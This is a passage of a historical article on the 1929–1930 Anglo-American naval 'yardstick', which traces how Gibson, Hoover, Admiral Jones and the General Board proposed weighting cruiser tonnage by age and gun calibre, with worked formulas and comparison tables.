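# The Anglo-American naval yardstick of 1929–1930: an attempt to weight cruiser tonnage by age and gun calibre

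## The dispute over cruisers before 1929

The yardstick was a formula for comparing fleets of cruisers, the medium-sized warships that ranked below battleships. It reduced a ship's tonnage if the ship was old or if its guns had a calibre (bore width) below 8 inches. Two navies with different mixes of ships could then, in theory, agree that they were equal. The American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed the idea in a speech at Geneva in April 1929, and it brought Britain and the United States back to negotiation after a conference in 1927 had collapsed. The two governments never agreed on how much age and calibre should count, and the London Naval Treaty of April 1930 limited cruisers by unadjusted tonnage.

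### What each navy wanted from a cruiser

According to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), by the First World War the cruiser was mainly a scout for the battle fleet. It usually displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons. It could survive a destroyer's fire and work alone, so navies also used it to raid merchant shipping, escort convoys and lay mines.

Britain relied on imported food and had an empire to connect, so its case for cruisers began with trade routes. *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) reconstructs from the archives how the Naval Staff of the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, calculated its requirement in April 1927. The Staff arrived at 70 cruisers for the British Empire, with 25 based on a ratio of five for every three battleships and 45 based on the length of the sea routes and the density of trade on them.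 The same method gave the United States 47 and Japan 21.

Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland in 1916, publicly defended the figure of 70 cruisers. He said that 12 of the 45 trade cruisers would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving 33 to watch 80,000 miles of routes, or about one ship for every 2,500 miles. For this work numbers mattered more than size, and a navy with bases all over the world could manage with ships of modest range. But Jellicoe conceded that nothing could keep raiders out altogether, and Fanning concludes that by Jellicoe's own reasoning 70 cruisers, or any other number, would have been inadequate. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, also doubted that 70 was the minimum.

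American requirements came largely from the General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy. Braisted (1991) writes in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that its advice was "sometimes followed, sometimes ignored, and sometimes not even asked." American planners took the possibility of war with Japan most seriously. They expected to lose Guam and the Philippines early and then to fight their way back across the Pacific, where the United States had few bases. The board therefore wanted a 10,000-ton cruiser with a range of 10,000 miles, a speed of 35 knots and 8-inch guns. Many officers thought the newest American cruisers, the 7,050-ton Omaha class, had too little range.

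The choice of gun was less clear-cut than the choice of range. A 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds, and sailors could load it by hand. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery, which slowed the rate of fire. Studies for the board found that the smaller gun would score more hits, while the larger one would fire a greater weight of shell and be slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. The board chose the 8-inch gun, and Fanning suspects it did so because the gun was larger. The board also could not imagine Congress paying for a large number of small cruisers.

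### The Washington rules of 1922

Five powers signed a naval treaty in Washington in February 1922 that limited each one's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The treaty text, printed in the American diplomatic series Foreign Relations of the United States under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 to Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each.

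The unit was standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A navy whose ships needed a great deal of fuel to cross an ocean therefore did not have to count it against its limit.

The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British replied that they could not then limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. According to Fanning, only an American guarantee of French security could have settled the matter, and the United States refused to give one. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a limit on each ship instead. Article XI barred the powers from acquiring any warship above 10,000 tons other than a capital ship or an aircraft carrier, and Article XII barred guns above 8 inches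 on every new warship except a capital ship. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, traces the numbers to the British Hawkins class, ships of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and adds that the British were already claiming that they needed 70 cruisers. The American navy had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers since before the conference, so the limit suited it.

Navies soon made the treaty's limit for a single cruiser their standard design. The treaty had also stopped most battleship construction for ten years, so the "treaty cruiser" of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was the strongest gun-armed ship that a navy could build freely. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen of them under construction, and Japan had eight building or projected. The United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress authorized in 1924.

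Hughes used the word "Yardstick" before the formula existed, when he asked the General Board in 1921 for one to govern limitation. The Washington delegates settled on plain tonnage because it was simple and because calibre, age, speed and armour usually corresponded to tonnage. That was a poor assumption for cruisers. In February 1927, according to official British figures that Szudarek reprints, Britain had 48 completed cruisers totalling 238,400 tons, and the United States had 32 totalling 269,425 tons. The United States had more tonnage, but many of its ships dated from between 1893 and 1908 and were too slow for offensive operations, and its navy had commissioned no new cruiser from 1908 until 1923.

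### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to a further conference to extend the Washington ratios to the smaller classes of warship. France and Italy declined to take part, and the British, American and Japanese delegations met at Geneva on 20 June 1927. They had held no preliminary talks on their proposals. The Americans thought such talks unnecessary because Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the General Board's authority on arms limitation, had concluded from visits to London that the British accepted equality. The Admiralty wanted the advantage of surprise.

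Gibson, who led the American delegation with Jones beside him, proposed a total for cruisers of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. He left the 1922 limits on individual ships unchanged. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, instead wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio only to cruisers with 8-inch guns, and to limit all later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. He named no total at first. When the Americans pressed for one privately, the British gave a figure of 70 cruisers, 15 of them of 10,000 tons and 55 smaller, amounting to about 600,000 tons, double the top of the American range. The British delegation had calculated that the American total would leave the empire with about 30 cruisers if the ships stayed at 10,000 tons each.

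Both governments said they accepted parity between their fleets. Bridgeman told the press that the United States was free to match whatever Britain built. This offered little to an American government that wanted to spend less, and many in London disliked even the principle of parity. The Cabinet heard that British cruisers had to spread out along the trade routes while American ones could gather at any point, so equal fleets would leave the Americans stronger wherever they gathered. Churchill argued that Britain's navy was its life and America's only a matter of prestige: "Parity for the former is supremacy for the latter." The General Board, in turn, held that equal fleets would still leave Britain the greater sea power, because Britain had the bases and a five-to-one lead in large merchant ships that could be converted to cruisers.

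British delegates repeatedly said that their needs were absolute, whatever others built. According to Time's *International Cruiser Crux*, Gibson tested this by suggesting a settlement that met most of the demand for 7,500-ton cruisers but gave the United States a slight lead in 10,000-ton ones. Bridgeman answered that Britain would build up to the American total "ship for ship." This reply made the British look inconsistent, but it fitted the Naval Staff's April paper fairly well, because the paper called only the 45 trade cruisers an absolute need and tied the ships that worked with the battle fleet to a ratio.

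On 5 July Jones told the technical committee that the United States would consider nothing above 400,000 tons. The General Board had the same ceiling and regarded any higher limit as practically no limit at all. Jones supposed that 400,000 tons would leave room for twenty-five 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, but Braisted thinks he was probably quite wrong. The British and Japanese then worked out a compromise, which Gibson received on 17 July. It allowed Britain and the United States each up to 500,000 tons of surface auxiliary vessels, which included cruisers and destroyers, and twelve 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. The remaining cruisers could carry nothing larger than 6-inch guns. The American delegation advised Washington to reject the compromise. It objected, among other things, to the rule on guns, to a better ratio for Japan, and to permission to keep a quarter of the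 tonnage in over-age ships, because the British and Japanese ships in that class were newer than the American ones.

The Cabinet recalled its delegates, considered giving way on the 8-inch gun, and decided against it. Their final proposal accepted twelve or more 8-inch cruisers for each of the two larger navies but still forbade the 8-inch gun on smaller ones. The conference adjourned on 4 August without a treaty. Total tonnage had by then become at least partly negotiable, but the dispute over the smaller cruisers' guns remained unresolved.

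The difference between 6-inch and 8-inch guns mattered partly because of merchant ships. The 1922 treaty let owners strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns of up to 6 inches. A converted liner might therefore match the guns of a 6-inch cruiser, but an 8-inch cruiser would outrange it. Wythe Williams of the *New York Times* had described the British preference for the 6-inch gun as a trick to exploit this. The Admiralty also had a technical motive. By 1926 its own 8-inch gun could not keep up a high shell velocity for more than a few rounds, and one gunnery director had half-heartedly suggested abolishing it.

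### From Geneva to the American programme of 1929

Britain and France next reached a tentative agreement without the United States, made public in September 1928. It would have strictly limited cruisers with 8-inch guns, the type the United States wanted, while leaving those with 6-inch guns or smaller, the type Britain wanted, unrestricted. The General Board called the terms "totally unacceptable," and the agreement never took effect. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the low point of Anglo-American relations to this period, after Geneva and the failed compromise with France.

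Congress, meanwhile, had started to fund cruisers. By February 1929 the United States had 33 modern cruisers built, building or authorized, 23 of them with eight-inch guns. Braisted puts the whole programme at just over 300,000 tons, which matches 23 ships at 10,000 tons each plus 70,500 tons for the ten Omahas. This was roughly the total that Gibson had offered for each navy in 1927. The programme gave the Americans bargaining power they had lacked at Geneva. It also committed them to a cruiser fleet with more than three-quarters of its tonnage in eight-inch ships, the type that the British most wanted to restrict. The Admiralty still wanted far more cruisers, most of them with six-inch guns.

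### Equal tons

If one navy builds a 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns and another builds two cruisers of 5,000 tons each with six-inch guns, both use the same amount of tonnage under a limit on total tonnage. Whether the two ships together match the larger one in fighting value depends on the circumstances of the battle.

An 8-inch shell weighs as much as two and a half 6-inch shells. A 6-inch gun must therefore fire two and a half times as fast as an 8-inch gun to deliver the same weight of shell, and hand-loading may not be fast enough. At long range the larger ship has the advantage because its guns are more accurate and its shells do more damage. At shorter range this advantage shrinks and may reverse, since British gunnery experts thought lighter guns were better at piercing decks at such distances. Two smaller ships can also separate to attack from two sides, and one hit cannot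 disable both.

Away from battle, two smaller cruisers have an advantage over one large one because they can patrol two trade routes at once. But the Admiralty estimated that even a 7,500-ton cruiser could travel only 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed, short of the 10,000 that the General Board wanted for the Pacific, and a 5,000-ton ship would very likely carry less fuel still. A British officer responsible for merchant shipping in the Indian Ocean would probably prefer the two smaller ships. An American officer planning a voyage to Manila would prefer the single large ship, and would want to know the age of the other two before agreeing that the fleets were equal.

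## How a weighted tonnage formula came to be proposed

### The request of 1921

American officials had looked for a common measure of naval strength once before, in the summer of 1921, after President Warren Harding called the Washington conference. Braisted writes that Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, asked the General Board what constituted a "naval unit" and what would be an "equitable relativity" of strength among the five navies, and that Hughes asked the board for his yardstick two weeks later.

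The board answered with tonnage totals rather than a formula. It treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power and proposed that Britain and the United States each build up to a million tons of them, and Japan to 600,000. It reasoned that only the American navy could balance Britain in the Atlantic and check Japan in the Pacific. Hughes, advised by Roosevelt and one of the board's own captains, instead proposed stopping construction at about half the board's levels, and this plan became the basis of the 1922 treaty. When the word "yardstick" came back into use in 1929, the dispute was over cruisers.

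### Jones at the State Department, February 1929

At a State Department meeting in February 1929, Admiral Jones suggested a formula to determine "a strategic value for lighter cruisers armed with six inch guns," using the 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns as the standard of comparison. He was an unlikely source for a compromise. After the Geneva conference of 1927 he had told the Secretary of the Navy that the British demands left him "entirely outraged," and in 1928 he suspected a dangerous combination behind the Anglo-French agreement.

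According to Braisted, a weighted formula appealed because it seemed able to fit both the American programme and the existing British cruisers under the 300,000 tons that Gibson had offered in 1927. Britain's 48 completed cruisers of 1927 came to 238,400 tons, and the thirteen treaty cruisers then under construction would add up to 130,000 more. If those thirteen counted in full, Britain could keep all its cruisers within the limit only if each ton of the other 48 counted as roughly 0.7 of a standard ton.

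The suggestion seems not to have circulated widely within the Navy. Curtis Wilbur, the outgoing Secretary of the Navy, was apparently unaware of it when he advised the State Department to put off any new commitment until the next naval conference, due in 1931.

By then both governments were readier to try something new. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, admitted to his ambassador in Washington that month that since the breakdown at Geneva, "I have not got a policy." Herbert Hoover became president in March. Coolidge warned him that he doubted discussions of parity would make much progress, but Hoover invited Gibson, an old friend, to the White House to work on new proposals. Fanning writes that the two men talked after morning games of medicine ball and built their proposals on the February meeting.

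Gibson and another American diplomat, Hugh Wilson, also met secretly with Sir Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office, so the British delegate, Lord Cushendun, knew roughly what to expect. When reporters asked Cushendun about rumours of naval talks before he left for Geneva, he replied that he and Gibson would probably not confine their conversations to the beauty of Mont Blanc, according to the Gisborne Times's *Naval Limitation* (1929).

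### Gibson's speech of 22 April

Gibson spoke to the Preparatory Commission, a League of Nations body that was drafting a treaty for a general disarmament conference. The commission had argued for years about how to limit navies. France wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage, which it could divide among ship types as it chose. The United States, Britain and Japan wanted a separate total for each category. Gibson had agreed the text of his speech with President Hoover. It appears in full in a note to Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1929), the transcript of a press briefing the day after the speech.

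Gibson began by restating the American position that limiting tonnage within categories was still the "simplest, fairest, and most practical method," though he conceded that it did not measure strategic strength exactly. His largest concession was to accept, as a basis for discussion, a French scheme that gave each navy a total tonnage, divided it among the categories, and let the navy transfer an agreed percentage from one category to another. He accepted only the method and left all figures to a later conference.

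Gibson then turned to the yardstick, one of the "supplementary methods" that his government was willing to consider. He described it in three sentences and did not use the word "yardstick" anywhere in the speech. He said that, if this seemed desirable, the United States would consider a way of estimating "equivalent naval values" that took account of more than displacement. Where the ships in a category varied markedly, a formula for "equivalent tonnage" might include factors "such as age, unit displacement, and caliber of guns." (Unit displacement is the size of the individual ship.) He gave no weights or examples, and added only that his government had studied various methods of comparison and that the delegation could discuss them whenever the subject came up.

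Later accounts differ from this passage on two points. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, describes the formula as a way to compare different categories of warship. Gibson's sentence is about variation within a category, so it would allow comparing a large cruiser with a small one, but not a cruiser with a submarine. Price also lists speed among the factors, and Fanning lists it with a "perhaps." Gibson did not mention speed, though his "such as" did not exclude it, and Cushendun raised it in his reply.

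Most of the speech was about politics. Gibson argued that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments had renounced war as an instrument of national policy, gave them an opportunity to disarm that they should not postpone. He said that naval needs were relative, because each country's depended chiefly on what the others had. If governments insisted on absolute needs, as the British had done in 1927, each would remain free to build as it chose. The United States would agree to any reduction "however drastic" that left no type of warship unrestricted. This condition ruled out the Anglo-French scheme of 1928.

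Near the end of his speech, Gibson said that "we need no exact balance of ships and guns," because only the idea of conflict could justify one. He wanted a common-sense agreement between friends. Earlier he had called all methods "of secondary importance." Although he had just offered a formula for comparing fleets more exactly, these remarks suggest that he cared about it mainly as a way to restart talks.

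### Hoover's remarks the next day

Hoover gave the formula much more importance than Gibson had. Speaking on background, so reporters could not quote him, he said that he and Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, regarded a new formula as the key to reducing armaments. He said all further progress depended on finding a basis other than tonnage, because tonnage alone could never produce general agreement and "does not represent the fighting strength of ships." Gibson had just called limitation by tonnage the fairest method available. Hoover also spoke of five or six factors, while Gibson had named three.

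Hoover disliked the word "compromise," although Gibson had used it. He preferred to say that the two sides were looking for "a new base for discussion," and he asked the reporters not to quote him on that either. He said relative strength was not under discussion, since the United States had always insisted on parity. The speech made the formula seem like an optional addition to category limits, but Hoover told the reporters that an agreement depended on it.

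### Who devised it

The press credited Hoover. Time described Gibson as a "sprightly pawn" that the President had advanced, and wrote in May that Hoover had "personally devised" a method of comparing fleets by an algebraic formula. Price also attributes the approach to Hoover, and states that Gibson spoke without the advice or consent of the General Board or anyone in the Navy Department.

Jones himself said in London on 4 February 1930 that he might have originated the yardstick, but that it was intended only to deal with specific programmes at a particular time. He was answering Stimson, who had just remarked on its "futility". Jones had little to gain by then from claiming a failed idea, which makes the remark more believable. It also fits his suggestion in February 1929 of a formula that would bring two particular fleets under one particular ceiling.

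Braisted nevertheless thinks Jones probably did not invent the yardstick, though he credits the admiral's counsel and prestige with helping its adoption. On 28 April 1929, six days after the speech, Jones privately called the idea "a mess" and "merely a method of approach," because it came without quantities. Fanning finds this surprising because Jones had heard the idea in February and not objected. On Braisted's evidence, Jones had even put it forward himself. He may have disliked how Gibson and Hoover had turned his proposed comparison between two types of cruiser into a general offer with an open list of factors.

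Price says that nobody consulted the Navy. This is right about the General Board, which, as far as Braisted can tell, learned of the proposal only afterwards, but it is too strong if it includes Jones. Although Jones had retired in 1927, he attended the Geneva session, and the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* lists him as naval adviser to the Preparatory Commission for all but one of its sessions since 1926.

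Jones probably raised the idea in February, whether or not he got it from someone else, and Hoover and Gibson then widened it and made it American policy. Time's account of a president with a finished equation is less plausible, because on 14 June Hoover wrote to his Secretary of the Navy, Charles Francis Adams, telling him to have Jones devise a yardstick based on displacement, age and gun calibre.

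### The reception

Cushendun replied immediately, according to the Southland Times's *Naval Tonnage* (1929). He said that a system of equivalent values was the right way to solve the problem, and that he thought his government had been investigating one to some extent. But he said the matter was extremely technical and he could not commit Britain to any result. The Soviet delegate, Maxim Litvinov, was pleased with the speech but said that his pessimism would remain incurable until concrete proposals followed.

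In the House of Commons on 24 April, Chamberlain welcomed the "new criteria" and the flexibility they offered for fitting agreed strengths to each power's circumstances. He maintained that Britain and the United States had never differed about relative strength, only about how to divide warships into categories. Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour member and former naval officer, objected that the answer accepted nothing definite and reminded Chamberlain that the 1927 conference had failed over categories (Hansard, 1929).

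British newspapers were almost uniformly friendly to the speech. *Fresh Hope for Naval Disarmament*, an article in The Spectator, predicted that people would remember it as the commission's turning point. The magazine accepted Britain's technical objections to equal cruiser tonnage as genuine, but it discussed the technical factors in only half a sentence because it thought the Kellogg-Briand Pact had made war between the two countries impossible.

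The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Disarmament* (1929) collected reports from the other capitals. American officials were delighted with the European response, but Fred Britten, chairman of the House naval committee, called the speech "a complete surrender" of the principles the Americans had defended in 1927. Officials in Tokyo said they would support any rational plan for reducing navies, but Britten's attack made them doubt how far the United States would move. In London the Cabinet reportedly told Cushendun to explore the problem and ruled out a naval conference before the general election.

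Much of this goodwill was easy to offer, because there were no weights for anyone to accept or reject. Gibson was ready to disclose details in confidence to any government that asked. According to *Time*, neither Britain nor Japan had asked by the time the commission adjourned in early May. *Naval Armaments*, a New Zealand press report, carries a Geneva dispatch of 30 April that describes the commission as waiting for the American delegation to produce a scheme, so each side was leaving the next step to the other. The same report includes London news under the heading "Details known to Britain," so the British may have known the details without asking. *Time* added that four days after the adjournment, American naval experts in Geneva gave a copy of the plan to Bridgeman, who was still in charge of the Admiralty. Given Hoover's request to Jones in June, the plan was probably an outline without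 the weights filled in.

### Dawes's procedure

Labour formed a government after the election, with Ramsay MacDonald as prime minister. The former Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, had spoken to him after Gibson's speech and found him enthusiastic. Charles Dawes, who had been Coolidge's vice president, arrived in London in June as the new American ambassador.

Hoover had concluded from the Paris peace talks of 1919 that governments should settle the broad principles before a conference met. He also blamed naval officers for much of what had gone wrong in 1927, and Stimson told the British that civilians would run the negotiations this time. Under the agenda that Dawes carried, the officers' one task was to help devise a yardstick. Stimson would work one out with American naval advisers, try to persuade Britain and Japan to do the same, and then compare the three in the hope of finding one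 that satisfied everybody.

Dawes explained the procedure in a speech to the Pilgrims Society in London, a passage of which the Thames Star reprinted as *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929). He said that naval experts could certainly find a way to evaluate the fighting strength of ships. But if officers from several navies met to settle on one definition, he said, "I personally should expect a failure to agree." He therefore proposed that each government get a definition from its own experts. A committee of statesmen would then work out the "inevitable compromise" between the definitions, consulting the experts again if necessary. The statesmen would also write the final agreement, in terms that the man on the street could understand.

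The Spectator (1929) gave a reason for keeping the officers apart. An expert advising a government should not let politics affect his advice, so the give and take of negotiation conflicted with his professional duty. Dawes held to this view and, the magazine reported, maintained in November that talks primarily between experts would have reached no agreement.

His plan required each navy's experts to define equality in the abstract, but they had little incentive to do so because they already knew which ships their own navy had and which it wanted. The higher the formula rated six-inch cruisers, the fewer of them Britain could keep under a given ceiling, and the more tonnage the United States could claim to match the British fleet. American officers therefore had reason to praise the small cruiser and British officers to disparage it, the reverse of what each had argued in 1927. Having the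 two groups draft separately avoided direct arguments between them, but it left the statesmen to choose between their numbers.

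## The formulas the American navy wrote

The American experts had no definition ready when Dawes asked each government to get one. In April Gibson had told Craigie that a yardstick was "ready in the President's safe." Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, finds no justification for this claim, although Hoover had been thinking about the problem. In London in late June, Gibson had to explain that the President had sent the yardstick back to the Navy Department for "certain repairs and modifications." American officers wrote two formulas that summer, Jones's in June and the General Board's on 1 August. According to Braisted, the Americans did not tell the British what weights either formula used.

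### Jones's formula

Secretary Adams first asked the General Board for the basis of a yardstick on 31 May. According to Hall, the Board answered on 10 June that it was "improbable" that anyone could calculate a ship's real combat value, or that governments could agree on how much tonnage, armament and speed should each count. Hoover turned to Jones four days later. Price finds this choice hard to explain, because he holds Jones largely responsible for the failure at Geneva in 1927. The dates suggest that Hoover chose Jones because he had just tried the Board and had got very little from it.

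Besides the yardstick based on displacement, age and gun calibre, Hoover wanted one for comparing different categories of warship, and the number of cruisers that would "exactly" give parity with the Royal Navy. Jones answered the first request with a formula:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's battle efficiency, which is the same thing as its equivalent tonnage. D is its displacement in tons, A is the age factor and G is the gun factor. A new ship has an age factor of 1, and Jones subtracted 0.02 for every year after that:

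A = 1 − 0.02n

where n is the ship's age in years. A ten-year-old cruiser therefore counts for 80 per cent of its tonnage. At twenty years, the maximum age that Jones recommended for a cruiser, it counts for 60 per cent.

Jones gave no exact number of cruisers. He wrote that the United States needed superiority in combat vessels to match Britain and, according to Hall, stressed the American lack of overseas bases. So Jones would not have considered the two fleets equal even if their totals were equal under his own formula. Hall cites a memorandum of 18 June but mentions no formula in it, and concludes that the Navy Department had offered no helpful ideas. Price takes the formula from a letter of 20 June, so Jones may have written twice.

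Braisted describes the age factor differently, saying Jones expected cruisers to deteriorate "a good deal more rapidly toward the end" of their lives. Subtracting 0.02 every year hardly produces this effect, since the yearly loss rises only from 2 per cent of a new ship's value to a little over 3 per cent of a nineteen-year-old ship's. But both historians say Jones valued a cruiser at 60 per cent after twenty years, and Price explicitly states the subtraction rule, citing Jones's letter, so a straight-line decline is the safer reading. Jones may have described a faster decline in words and then simplified it, or Braisted may have been thinking of the General Board's formula, which does fall faster with age.

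### The discount for six-inch guns

Jones set the gun factor at 1 for eight-inch guns and 0.96 for six-inch guns. A new six-inch cruiser of 7,000 tons would therefore count as 6,720 tons. Dividing six by eight would have given a factor of 0.75, and the same ship would have counted as 5,250 tons.

According to Braisted, Jones warned against measuring guns by calibre alone because the hand-worked six-inch gun fired faster than the power-operated eight-inch gun and so delivered the same weight of shell. He also thought the six-inch gun was fully as effective at normal battle ranges.

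Figures from Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the United States Fleet, support the first reason. Price reports that Pratt credited the six-inch gun with nine rounds a minute and the eight-inch gun with three. With shells of 100 and 250 pounds, the smaller gun would fire 900 pounds a minute and the larger one 750. By this measure, the six-inch gun's factor should have been 1.2 relative to the eight-inch gun, but by the weight of a single shell it would be 0.4. Any formula with a gun factor therefore had to assume something about how cruisers would fight.

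Jones's second reason depended on what range was normal. Fanning describes how American officers advising their delegation at the 1930 London conference disagreed about the two guns. Captain W. W. Smyth of the Bureau of Ordnance, which handled the Navy's weapons, preferred the eight-inch gun and cited tables from the Naval War College. A study he agreed with seemed to confirm that the larger gun scored better at long range. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, the chief of design at the Bureau of Construction and Repair, argued that a new six-inch gun could match the eight-inch gun in many respects and that the eight-inch cruisers had too little protection.

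Captain Harry Yarnell, the Navy's chief engineer, agreed with Van Keuren and proposed a 10,000-ton cruiser with twelve six-inch guns. At Pratt's rate of fire, those guns would deliver 10,800 pounds of shell a minute, and a ship would need more than fourteen eight-inch guns to equal that. Pratt also wanted six-inch guns to stop destroyer attacks. But the General Board expected some cruisers to work alone against commerce raiders armed with six-inch guns, and it wanted those cruisers to have eight-inch guns.

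Nobody could settle the matter from experience. The *Salt Lake City*, the first of the new American eight-inch cruisers, did not enter service until 11 December 1929, almost six months after Jones wrote his formula, and Fanning points out that neither the American nor the British navy had used either sort of cruiser in battle. Pratt's rates of fire measure only the weight of shell fired, not the weight that hits. Jones's reasons justify a factor well above 0.75 if cruisers fight at moderate range, but they do not show why it should be 0.96 rather than, say, 0.90.

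### The General Board's objections

Stimson had his own idea for a formula, which he sent to Adams on 9 July. It compared ships by category and size instead of by guns. In the example that Hall gives, 8,100 tons of large cruisers would equal 9,000 tons of cruisers below 5,000 tons each, or 10,000 tons of destroyers. (Hall also describes the percentages the other way round, so that larger ships would count for less per ton. The example is more likely to be right, since Stimson was about to propose the 10,000-ton cruiser as the standard of fighting value.)

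The Board rejected the scheme within a week. According to Price, it called comparison across classes "unsound in principle," because a navy's strength depended on the tasks it gave each class, not simply on the sum of its ships' strengths. The Board saw no easy way to put those tasks into a formula. No tonnage of destroyers, for instance, could do a cruiser's work in the Pacific.

The Board added that Stimson's idea would put the United States in a position of "hopeless inferiority." Neither historian records how the Board reached this conclusion. One possible reason is that the United States had more destroyers than Britain. If destroyers and cruisers counted towards the same total, the formula would credit the United States with a great deal of strength that its navy could not use where it needed cruisers.

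Hall reports two further objections. If the United States recognized two categories of cruiser, it might have to operate the smaller kind, which did not suit its needs. And no calculation of combat strength could allow for the conditions of an actual war, so any result would be dangerously arbitrary.

The Board thought that if the government had to have a formula, it should include only displacement and age. Other factors, it said, "would only make for complexity and disagreement on evaluation." Price places this advice in the July reply, and Hall in the reply of 10 June. According to Braisted, the Board ranked plain tonnage by category first, as the most dependable measure, then age, as still easy to understand, and last a formula that combined tonnage, age and calibre. It also noted that the age and gun factors were subjective because somebody had to choose their values.

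This last objection applies to age as much as to guns, since a ship's age and the calibre of its guns are equally easy to check and the difficulty is deciding how much each should count. The Board may have found age easier to accept because every ship grows old, whereas a gun factor lowers the value of only one type of cruiser. A gun factor would also have written into an agreement the distinction between two kinds of cruiser that the Board wanted to avoid.

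The Board's advice did not change what Stimson told the British. In a telegram of 11 July, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), he named displacement, guns and age as the elements of the yardstick.

### The General Board's formula

The Board submitted its own formula on 1 August, in a report that opened by warning the administration not to reduce the navy to the "verge of national insecurity." As it had advised, the formula left out the guns:

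E = D × A

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

Price writes that the Board supplied a table of values for A and K, but he does not reproduce it. The value of K for cruisers can be inferred, because Braisted reports that the Board put a cruiser's value at 50 per cent after twenty years. When n is 20, (n − 2)(n + 7) is 18 × 27, or 486. For A to equal 0.50, K must be twice 486, or 972. The calculations below use this inferred value, but the existence of a table suggests that K may have had more than one value.

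With K at 972, a ship keeps its full value until it is two years old. (For a brand-new ship the formula gives slightly more than 1, so the Board presumably counted the first two years as 1.) The ship then loses value increasingly fast, from about 1 per cent of its original value in its third year to 2 per cent in its eighth and 4.5 per cent in its twentieth. Jones's formula takes off 2 per cent every year.

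| Age in years | Jones's age factor | Board's age factor (K = 972) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The Board's age factor is higher than Jones's until a ship is a little over fifteen years old, and lower after that. The choice between them therefore mattered most for a navy with many cruisers close to retirement.

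The Board's formula left out the gun factor, which is equivalent to setting it at 1, so a ton of six-inch cruiser counted as much as a ton of eight-inch cruiser of the same age. This was odd for a body that had insisted on the eight-inch gun for years, but it followed from the Board's wish to keep the formula simple.

### Three cruisers in 1936

In a later State Department telegram with the same title, Stimson proposed comparing the fleets as they would stand in 1936, and the example below uses that date. The first ship is an American eight-inch cruiser of 10,000 tons that is five years old. The second is an Omaha of 7,050 tons that entered service in 1924, so it is twelve years old. The third is a British six-inch cruiser of 4,850 tons that is sixteen years old.

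Price gives the Omahas 7,500 tons each, but the Board seems to have used 7,050. Price reports a total of 315,500 tons for the Board's recommended fleet, which is the sum of ten Omahas at 7,050 tons, twenty-one eight-inch cruisers at 10,000 tons, and the 35,000 tons of new six-inch cruisers that the Board later accepted.

Under Jones's formula the Omaha is worth 7,050 × 0.76 × 0.96, or about 5,140 tons. Under the Board's formula it is worth 7,050 × 0.805, or about 5,670 tons. The table gives the results for all three ships, with an extra column that keeps Jones's age factor but lowers the gun factor to 0.75.

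| | Actual tons | Jones (G = 0.96) | Jones's age factor, G = 0.75 | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American eight-inch cruiser, age 5 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,630 |
| Omaha, age 12 | 7,050 | 5,140 | 4,020 | 5,670 |
| British six-inch cruiser, age 16 | 4,850 | 3,170 | 2,470 | 3,240 |
| British ships needed to equal the American eight-inch cruiser | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

In Jones's formula, the age factor removes 32 per cent of the British ship's tonnage, and the gun factor removes less than 3 per cent more. The 1927 conference had broken down over the six-inch and eight-inch guns, yet the formula gave the two calibres nearly equal weight.

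A gun factor of 0.75 lowers the ratings of the Omaha and the British ship by the same proportion, about 22 per cent, so both count for less against the eight-inch cruiser but compare with each other as before. Britain would need 2.8 of its old ships to match one new American eight-inch cruiser under Jones's formula, and 3.6 with the lower factor.

The Board's formula has no gun discount, but at sixteen years its steeper age curve more than makes up for this, so it gives 3.0, slightly more than Jones's. If the British ship were ten years old, Jones's formula would allow Britain more ships than the Board's.

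### Why each side gained by underrating its own ships

Suppose that parity means equal totals of equivalent tonnage, and leave age aside. Each navy's total is then its eight-inch tonnage plus G times its six-inch tonnage. If the United States has more eight-inch cruisers than Britain, Britain must make up the difference with six-inch cruisers, and the amount it needs is:

extra British six-inch tonnage = American lead in eight-inch tonnage ÷ G

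The lower the value of G, the more six-inch tonnage Britain could claim. In mid-August the American proposal gave the United States 23 eight-inch cruisers and Britain 15, an American lead of 80,000 tons at 10,000 tons per ship. The table shows what Britain could claim in return.

| Gun factor | Extra British six-inch tonnage | British margin in total cruiser tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the Board's formula) | 80,000 | 0 |
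| 0.96 (Jones) | 83,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.75 | 106,700 | 26,700 |
| 0.50 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

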